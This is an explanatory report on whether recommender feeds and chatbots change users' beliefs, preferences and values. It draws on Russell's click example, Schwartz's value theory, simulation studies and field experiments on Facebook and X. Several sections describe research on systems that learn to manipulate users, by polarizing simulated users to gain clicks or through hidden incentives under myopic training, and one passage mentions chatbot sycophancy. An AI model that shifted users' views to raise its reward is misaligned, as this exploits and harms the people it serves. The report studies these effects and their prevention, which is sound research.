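# Whether AI systems change human values and thought, and how far human choices about their use explain it

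## The two claims and the terms they use

People now do much of their reading, deciding and writing through software. A recommender system selects and orders the items each user sees, as in a social media feed. A decision system scores or ranks people or cases for a decision-maker, such as a judge or a loan officer. Chatbots answer questions, draft letters and give advice. People often conflate two claims about these systems. One is that AI systems change what people believe and value. The other, the human-choice argument, is that any such change is due to people's decisions about what to automate and how.

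### Russell's example

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of the first claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. Russell writes that feed algorithms typically have clicks as their objective, which is the measurable quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. (Clicks are one form of engagement, which also includes viewing time, likes, replies and shares.) He argues that such an algorithm gets more clicks by changing users than by learning what they already like and supplying more of it. Suppose a reader with mixed tastes clicks on three of every ten recommended articles, because the system often guesses wrong. If months of one-sided articles turn that reader into a partisan who clicks on six of every ten, clicks have doubled even though the system is no better at guessing than before.

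The political part of the example also assumes that people with extreme views click more predictably than others. Russell offers no measurement of this. In the longer excerpt reprinted on the website Philosophies of Life, Russell allows that some kind of article might draw die-hard centrists just as reliably, but finds it hard to imagine what it would be. The book then lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

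In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum responding to the passage, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes but doubted that current ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argued, and the gain would probably be tiny compared with that from showing people what they already like. zdgroff also questioned whether users' preferences had changed at all. A user who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its next videos, but may want the same things as before and just know one more place to find them.

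Another participant in zdgroff's thread offered a simpler explanation of extreme feeds: people click on extreme content, so a system that maximizes clicks supplies it, and users become more extreme as a by-product. Users' views change in both explanations, but only in Russell's does training produce such a feed because the change in views leads to more clicks later. Whether a real system could learn to exploit this effect is a technical question that depends on how its training counts future clicks. The question about wanting and knowing is conceptual. A third participant thought the line between wanting and knowing was thin, and asked which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall on.

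### Belief, attitude, preference and value

Take a commuter, Ana, whose city proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre.

Ana's beliefs are what she takes to be true, for instance that the charge would cut traffic by a fifth. Her attitude is her favourable or unfavourable view of the charge itself. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, distinguish the two by whether they can be checked against outside facts. At least some beliefs can, such as the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but few attitudes would pass a similar check across different people. They also warn that an attitude need not be stable and stored in memory, because people often form one on the spot from whatever information is in front of them. A survey straight after a video may therefore record a judgement that Ana would not make next week. Attitudes can also be about people.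 Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between how warmly someone feels towards their own party and towards the other.

A preference is a ranking of options. Ana may prefer the charge to a new ring road and still dislike both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation that belongs to a particular person. Ana can state her preference, or an observer can infer it from her choices, as a feed algorithm does. Stated and inferred preferences may differ, since many people click on things they would rank low if asked.

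Values are more general. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Ana's concern for the natural world is a value that bears on what she eats and how she votes, as well as on the charge. Schwartz (2022) calls values "beliefs", meaning convictions, tied to feeling, about what is worth pursuing, but in this report a belief is only what a person takes to be true.

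These terms let us state zdgroff's doubt precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferences that change because a person's beliefs change from those that change because their basic evaluations do. Suppose Ana rates a charge that clears the streets at +10, a charge that takes her money without reducing traffic at −5, and no charge at 0. She thinks the charge has a 30% chance of working, so its value to her is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5, and she prefers no charge. Then a video convinces her that the chance is 60%. The charge is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 to her, so she prefers it, although she rates each outcome the same as before.

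Alternatively, the video leaves her estimate at 30% but makes her care more about clean air, so that clear streets are now worth +15. The expected value of the charge is then 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × (−5) = 1, and her preference also flips. Someone who saw only her vote or her clicks could not tell the two cases apart. Each is a preference shift, a change in a user's preferences caused by what a system shows or says, but only the second changes anything like a value.

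Some economists would expect nearly every real case to be of the first kind. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and incomes could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, even if preferences stayed stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this covers every case. Belief-based models of preference change need strong assumptions, and it would be strange to say that a child who outgrows a favourite game has merely learned new facts about it. So the sceptic cannot assume that information explains every change either, and an experiment has to measure beliefs and values separately.

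### How a questionnaire measures values

Most of the research on values uses Schwartz's theory, which derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. The theory arranges these values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, a promotion at work brings both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, since pursuing one's own success often takes time away from helping people in need.

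| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure, which also borders on self-enhancement) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint that respects others' expectations), tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |
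| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close by), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle of values as a continuum and also divides it more finely into 19 values. The pattern of conflict and compatibility among values has better support than any particular list, and Schwartz reports finding it in samples from 67 nations.

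The same work shows how several values affect a single attitude in different directions. More than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3 rated their values and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who put more weight on conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who put more on universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. A person's attitude can also change while their values stay the same, if they learn something new or start to see the issue in the light of a different value.

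Researchers mostly measure values without asking about abstractions such as "equality". In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read one-sentence descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", which measures hedonism. They rate how similar each person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The longest version has 57 descriptions.

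Raw answers mislead because some people give high marks to everything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) use Schwartz's correction, subtracting each person's average mark from that person's scores. If Ana gives achievement a 5 and averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire, her adjusted score for achievement is +0.5. A neighbour who gives it a 4 and averages 3.5 also gets +0.5, so the two count as giving achievement the same priority. Adjusted scores sum to roughly zero, so a rise in one value's score lowers others, even if the person cares about those values as much as before. A "shift towards achievement" therefore always means a shift relative to the person's other values.

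Rahman and colleagues also separate a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a judgement, which vary with context. Ana might rank nature above comfort for most of her adult life but think mainly of comfort on a wet Monday. "AI changes people's values" could refer to either, and evidence that AI changes someone's priorities during a judgement does not establish that it changes their lasting hierarchy.

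### How an experiment isolates an effect

Values and preferences also change without the influence of software. According to Schwartz, people come to value self-direction more in jobs that allow freedom of choice, and security more when they face economic hardship. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence preferences, treats preference change as natural in itself. It measures a system's influence as the distance between how preferences develop with that system and how they would have developed under some baseline. Choosing the right baseline is a matter of judgement, and for a teaching program it might be a human tutor.

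Researchers can't observe Ana both with and without a treatment in the same month, so they compare groups of people assigned at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways no one measured. A later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the treatment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the platform X to either an algorithmically ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The baseline is X with a chronological feed, so the comparison can isolate the effect of ranking but not the effect of using X at all.

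When a study measures people before and after, the effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the comparison group. If support for the congestion charge rises by 0.34 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by 0.20 points among people who did not, the effect is 0.14 points. Whether that is a large effect depends on the scale. Because scales differ between studies, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

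If 1 SD is 1.4 points on the answer scale, an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average answer by 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 points. The average would rise by this much if 14 people in every 100 moved up by one point and the other 86 did not move, or if all 100 moved up by 0.14 points. We can't tell from the average alone which happened. On a question where answers vary less, and 1 SD is 0.7 points, the same 0.14-point change would be an effect of 0.2 SD.

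The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they received what they were assigned. Suppose researchers put 1,000 users on a chronological feed and 200 of them switch back on the first day. The researchers still count all 1,000. Dropping the 200 would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the 800 who remain may be more patient or less interested in politics than the comparison group. If the new feed moved the 800 by 0.125 SD and did not change the 200, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 SD. This is the effect of assigning a feed to a population, and it usually understates the feed's effect on people who actually use it.

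### What "due to human choice" can mean

An experiment finding that a feed changed people's views would support the first claim but neither strengthen nor weaken the human-choice argument. If a doctor prescribes a drug that makes a patient drowsy, both the drug and the prescription caused the drowsiness. Similarly, in Russell's example, the algorithm changes the user, and a company chose clicks as the objective. Russell describes how engineers usually build AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest".

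The two claims conflict only if the first is strengthened to say that AI would have the same effects whatever people decided, or the second to say that people's choices determine every effect, regardless of what the software does after its release. The stronger version of the first claim can be tested by changing one decision, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the effect changes. This requires knowing which decisions are involved, and a deployed system has at least five behind it.

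- The task. Someone decides to hand a job to software in the first place, such as choosing which posts Ana sees.
- The objective. Someone picks the quantity to increase, and the choice always leaves something out. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's argument that nobody can list every human goal and exception and weight them all correctly.
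- The training. Developers choose the data and feedback from which the system learns. In a chatbot this affects how much sycophancy it shows, that is, how far it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.
- The default settings. On X the algorithmic "For You" feed is the default, as the communication researcher Timothy Graham notes, so a user who does nothing gets it.
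- The use. Ana decides how long she scrolls, whether she changes the feed, and whether she asks a chatbot for facts or for reassurance.

Different people make these decisions, and few of them can make anyone else's. For example, the engineer set the objective and Ana decides how she spends her evening, but neither has a say in the other's decision.

"Due to" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a choice caused an effect, so that the effect would have been smaller or absent if the company had picked another objective. It can mean that the chooser intended the effect, as a political campaign intends its advertisements to win votes. Or it can mean that the chooser is responsible for the effect and ought to answer for it, usually because they could have foreseen and prevented it.

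Russell's feed fits the first sense but not the second. In its account of Russell's views, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the effect as a by-product of design and gives researchers the benefit of the doubt about their intentions. Responsibility is harder to assign and can change over time. Ignorance excuses an engineer who made clicks the objective before anyone suspected a problem, but not a company that knows of the effect and keeps the objective for the revenue. The Institute adds that researchers who know of the effect may lack the power to change the algorithm. Ana's decision to leave the default feed on is also a cause, but only in the sense that she could have switched it off. It would be odd to hold her responsible for an effect that nobody had told her about.

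## How a recommender system can change its users' preferences

Whether a feed could do what Russell describes depends on how engineers build and train it. In most feeds, software predicts how a user will respond to each item, ranks the items, shows her the top ones and records her responses, which engineers then use to retrain the software. If what she sees also changes her preferences, the software influences the responses it is later trained on, and some of the changes in her preferences will raise engagement.

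### The feedback loop

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of a large video recommender such as YouTube's. The system first cuts the catalogue down to a short list of candidates. A prediction model then estimates how the user would respond to each candidate, for example how likely she is to click and how long she would watch. A ranking formula combines these estimates into one score per item, and a last step may adjust the order, for instance to add variety.

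A simple ranking formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a company gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. Ana has a 30% chance of clicking on a report about the congestion charge and a 1% chance of sharing it, so the report scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.35. She has a 20% chance of clicking on an angry opinion piece and a 5% chance of sharing it, so it scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.45 and ranks above the report. If the company had given shares a weight of 1, the report would have ranked higher, by 0.31 to 0.25.

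Ana's response then becomes training data. The YouTube ranker that Wu and colleagues built trains continuously on what users did over the past few days.

This loop can introduce bias even if Ana's preferences never change, because the system only records responses to items it has shown. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes this bias from loops in which preferences change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), based on a field experiment, considers a system that underestimates a user's interest in a category. The system rarely shows that category, so it gets little evidence that its estimate is wrong. A temporary campaign that shows more of the category provides new evidence, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. In this account, the user liked the category all along, and only the system's estimate changed. A lasting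 change in what people see and click therefore does not establish that their preferences changed.

### A user who changes in response

To represent a user who changes, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the circumstances of later ones. Suppose Ana's feed shows her one news item per round, either dry or sensational. She clicks on dry news with probability 0.5. She clicks on sensational news with probability 0.4 at first, but each sensational item she sees raises that probability by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. An MDP has five parts.

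- The state, s, is the situation in the current round. Here it is Ana's present probability of clicking on sensational news, which starts at 0.4. A real system cannot observe this and has to rely on a record of her recent behaviour.
- The action, a, is what the system does, in this case showing dry or sensational news.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. In this example nothing is left to chance: dry news leaves s as it was, and sensational news raises it by 0.1 until it reaches 0.9.
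- The reward, R, is the objective expressed as a number for each round. A click earns 1 and no click earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.5 for dry news and s for sensational news.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A click k rounds from now counts as γᵏ clicks, so with γ = 0 only the current round matters.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning methods use trial and error, or records of past trials, to search for the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

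A myopic system, which plans only one step ahead, shows Ana dry news because it yields 0.5 expected clicks, compared with 0.4 for sensational news. Dry news doesn't change Ana, so the system makes the same choice every round, for an expected total of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks over ten rounds. A system that plans for all ten rounds and counts them equally shows sensational news every time, for an expected total of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5 clicks. It gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks than the myopic system in the first round, the same number in the second and more in every round after that.

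The system only has to plan over four rounds for sensational news to get more clicks, 2.2 against 2.0. Over three rounds, the two policies tie at 1.5 clicks. If the rounds go on forever and the system discounts later clicks by a factor of γ per round, sensational news is better whenever γ is above about 0.51.

### A shift without an incentive

Now suppose that Ana starts with a 0.55 chance of clicking on sensational news. The myopic system shows it to her because 0.55 is greater than 0.5. Her chance of clicking rises to 0.65 in the next round and reaches 0.9 by the fifth. The expected total over ten rounds is 8.2 clicks. The system makes the same choices as one that plans ahead, but it doesn't take its effect on Ana into account. It would have shown her sensational news even if her chance of clicking could not change.

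This matters for the human-choice argument because the decision that would prevent the shift depends on where Ana starts. Training the system to look only one step ahead prevents it if she starts at 0.4, but not if she starts at 0.55. Developers would then have to change something else, such as the objective. For example, they could count a click on sensational news as half a click. Even at 0.9, sensational news would then be worth only 0.45, less than dry news at 0.5, so neither system would show it.

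Random recommendations could also undo the protection that short-sightedness gives Ana when she starts at 0.4. Recommenders often show a few items at random to learn how users respond. The YouTube ranker, for example, occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. Two random showings of sensational news would move Ana from 0.4 to 0.6. Once retraining had captured this change, the short-sighted system would show her only sensational news.

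### Hidden incentives

Several research groups simulated such systems between 2020 and 2022. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether myopic training reliably stops a system from exploiting its influence on users. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for an algorithm changing the data it later receives. A news feed can do this by changing what its readers like, or by driving some readers away, as when inflammatory articles put off moderates. Both can make clicks easier to predict, but only the first is a preference shift.

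Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if exploiting it would improve a system's performance but the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They tested for this with a small game in which a program either cooperates or defects each round. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A program trained with γ = 0, meaning that it is trained to maximize only the current round's points, should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

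The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, even though the reward and the discount factor were unchanged. A program that had cooperated in the previous round had an extra point in the current one, so selection tended to keep the cooperators.

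Even without selection, a program using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although γ was 0. The program tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the point earned by cooperating in the round before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which, by design, each article shown to a user raised that user's interest in its topic. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy improved predictions, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection led to extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not gain from the effect. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating programs between separate environments, so that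 none stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the small games but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems that plan ahead. In its opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has the same data on both students, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A realistic model therefore needs a variable for the interests behind the clicks, which the system cannot observe but can affect.

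This gives the system two ways to get a higher reward. It can show something the user already likes, or it can change the user's hidden interests to get more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second "user tampering". They say that a system "exploits" user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. By this test, the planning system exploits tampering when Ana starts at 0.4, since it would otherwise have shown her dry news. It does not when she starts at 0.55, even though her interests end up the same.

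Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offered 30 articles in a row to one of five kinds of user, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Drawing on research into political polarization, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, so each one raised the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

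The recommender learned by Q-learning, in a simple version that provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It spent the next quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, to whom the assumed effect did not apply, the articles they liked. The same pattern appeared with kinds of user absent from its training.

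The tampering gained very little. A crude policy that showed articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source collected a similar number of clicks. This fits zdgroff's suspicion that changing people adds little to showing them what they already like. Even so, training led to the policy of tampering with the simulated users every time the researchers repeated it. A search for the highest reward will favor a policy that gains slightly more, even if it does users great harm, as long as that harm is not part of the reward.

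One possible fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original interests, so that it gets no extra reward for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system would serve people badly when their interests changed for other reasons. If Ana took up politics after a conversation with a friend, her feed would still be based on her old interests.

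The simulation provides little evidence about how often tampering happens, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing effect into it. It also does not distinguish beliefs from values. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and each simulated user consists only of three click probabilities.

### Estimating a shift in advance

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way for companies to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method starts from logs of what an existing system showed users and what they picked. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. The method assumes that people are more likely to pick what they prefer, and uses this assumption to predict her next pick from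 the estimate. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the picks in the logs.

The trained network can then simulate users' choices. The new recommender presents a list, the network simulates a pick, the pick is added to the user's history, and the process repeats. This forecasts how preferences would change under a system that no real person has used.

Because a forecast alone can't show whether a shift is bad, Carroll and colleagues name some "safe" shifts and treat large departures from them as a warning. Their two baselines are the user's initial preferences and what they call natural shifts, meaning the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random. They measure departure by how engaging the recommended items would be to someone with the baseline preferences. If a feed turns Ana into a fan of celebrity gossip, her engagement is high by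 her new preferences but low by her old ones.

The method was tested on simulated users, who drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with some preferences chose more predictably, so a system gained more by recommending to them. The table gives each system's total score over ten rounds, measured by users' current preferences and by the two baselines.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
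|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Planning ahead, with the baselines added to its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about 30% by drawing users toward a narrow set of preferences, using items that would not have appealed to them originally. The myopic system shifted users in the same direction, but less. Adding the two baselines to the objective removed most of the shift, but also reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. This also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the neural network's imitation of users (a sum of 15.52). Evaluation with the imitation overestimated the harmful system's sum, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked the systems correctly.

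Both baselines are debatable. Keeping Ana's preferences where they started would stop her from learning anything, and a random feed is hardly a natural condition. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these problems, as well as that they designed the simulation to give a planning system an incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

Later work has extended the theory. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods usually assume a fixed standard of success even though users' preferences change. This can give recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, and many chatbots trained on human feedback, an incentive to influence users in undesirable ways. *Constructive Alignment* limits how far preferences may shift from a baseline, both in total over a period and in any single step.

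Users may also deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Mollabagher (2025) models this behavior in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* and finds that, under certain conditions, it leaves users better off in both the short and the long term, even though they see less content. This assumes that people notice the drift, which the simulated users in the earlier studies could not do.

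### Whether deployed systems plan ahead

The main objection to this research is that it used only simulated users, who changed because researchers programmed them to. Another is that the incentive to change users matters most in systems trained to increase later engagement, and many deployed systems may not be trained that way. *RecoMind* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders as still scarce, partly because converting an existing system is costly and risky. According to Wu and colleagues, most published industrial systems, including ones at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, rank items by a hand-designed formula that combines predictions of short-term behaviour.

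Some large companies have nevertheless spent years training their systems for longer-term results. In *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), Facebook engineers describe using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The previous system scored each notification by its chance of leading to a click or a meaningful interaction, so it missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The new one estimated the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. Its reward was based on people's activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

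The engineers retrained the model daily on the behaviour of people who had received its notifications. In a live comparison, it performed as well as the old system at first and then better, and it replaced the old system for some types of notification. A related model, for people who run Facebook pages, was trained on several weeks of data to identify those likely to stay active if notified. These models control when people receive notifications, so they might change how often someone opens Facebook, but they do not select the news in the feed.

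YouTube's recommendations are closer to Russell's example. In 2019 *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* presented a reinforcement learning model that nominates candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the model's horizon at 4 to 10 hours and reports that its main innovation increased watch time by 0.85%. The survey notes that the original experiments did not measure the benefit of looking ahead separately. The demonstrated gains came from changing which videos the model nominated, and nobody measured whether viewers' preferences had changed.

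*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a second YouTube experiment, which compared the existing myopic policy with one that maximized engagement over a fixed number of days. YouTube went further with the ranker of Wu and colleagues, launching it on its Watch page and later on its Home and Shorts pages. This ranker maximizes a discounted total of future rewards, including those earned after a user leaves the page and returns by another route. The main reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watched, so the objective differs from Russell's clicks. The first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction.

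The longest documented horizon is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a model to minimize the time between a user's visits. They set the discount factor γ to 0.95 per visit, so a gap 14 visits later still counts about half as much as the next one. In a simulator, users returned slightly sooner with a version optimized for returns over many visits (1.96 days) than with one optimized for only the next return (2.00 days).

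In the live test, users with the new system opened the app more often than users with a conventionally tuned ranker. The difference grew for about 100 days and settled at 0.45%. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but users gradually forming a habit could produce a similar curve. Kuaishou then launched the system fully. The system controls content only indirectly, by setting the weights on eight predicted reactions, such as likes, comments and watch time. It could learn that a certain kind of user comes back sooner if the feed favours videos they are likely to comment on, but it could not plan a sequence of particular articles, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did.

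Recent papers show companies continuing in this direction, mostly over shorter periods:

- Kuaishou tested a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning in its main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the best version raised time in the app by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on a lighter one. Reinforcement learning can also optimize immediate responses, so its use alone is no proof of planning ahead.
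- Pinterest trained a model to predict whether people would return to images they had saved, on the same day or within a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on saved images rose by about 1%.
- Pinterest also tested training on "downstream" rewards, meaning engagement that follows later from a recommendation. The tests on its home feed ran for three to four weeks, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).
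- The model in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) maximizes the discounted reward over a single session. It beat conventional models in estimates made from logged data.
- For Kuaishou's search results, the developers of *SaFRO* (2026) used a simulator to predict whether users would return the next day, since logs cannot reveal how people would have responded to a different system.

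Some deployed systems do look ahead, although the published horizons mostly run from hours to weeks, while Russell's example takes months. Planning ahead raised clicks by half in Ana's case, but it improved most of these systems' main measures by about 1% or less. Such small gains are weak evidence that users stayed the same, however. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarized its users heavily while gaining almost no extra clicks.

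Even myopic models could end up changing users' preferences, because companies choose between them. Engineers typically test competing versions on different groups of users for weeks and launch the one with the better figures, which often include how many people come back. This resembles the population-based training that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If one version happened to make users easier to please, it would do better in the comparison, even if no model had planned the change and no engineer had noticed it.

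It is hard to tell from companies' papers whether recommender systems have changed users' preferences, because the papers measure clicks, viewing time, satisfaction and return visits, which can all rise whether or not preferences change. Researchers therefore have to ask users about their views directly, as field experiments on social media feeds have done.

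## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Most of the large field experiments on social media feeds took place in the United States, often around an election. They tested whether feeds change people's views by measuring beliefs, attitudes and affective polarization. They did not measure values in Schwartz's sense or test whether training had given the feeds an incentive to change people's views.

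### The Meta experiments of 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of experiments with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a randomly chosen group of users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The comparison group kept the default algorithm.

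People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. In their Facebook feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

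A second experiment tested the common worry that feeds keep people among those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common this was. About half of what the median American user saw came from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 15% came from the other side. Only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

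The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users, again for about three months. An average user in this group saw 92 such posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Posts from the other side replaced some of the missing posts, but posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more.

Before seeing the data, Nyhan and colleagues listed eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. None changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD on affective polarization, so its size doesn't explain why they found no measurable change in that outcome.

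Other changes to the feed had similar results. According to Iyer, hiding all reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw without detectably changing polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing political adverts from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

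### What the null results leave open

Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Their joint statement, in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), gives three possible reasons: a few months may be too short to change attitudes, the platforms had already been around for years, and people also get information elsewhere.

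A fourth is that little of what people see on Facebook is political. By Nyhan and colleagues' classification, 6.9% of what the median user saw was political. At that rate, someone who sees 267 posts a day, the average in their control group, would see about 18 political ones. If a little over half of these come from like-minded sources, cutting those by a third would remove only about three posts a day.

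Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, give a higher figure, 18%, but theirs is the political share of posts from the pages and groups that about 1,100 American users had chosen to follow, whether or not those posts reached the users' feeds. On either measure, most posts were not political.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. They point out that increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it does not make them less polarized. Their experiment also could not measure how years of using Facebook had already affected the participants.

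The chronological-feed experiment also has a problem with its comparison group. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, note that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they fell within the study period. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had set to limit misinformation more than usual.

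Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that largely overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that difference. This weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It is unknown whether attitudes would have changed if the experiment had compared the chronological feed with the ordinary algorithm.

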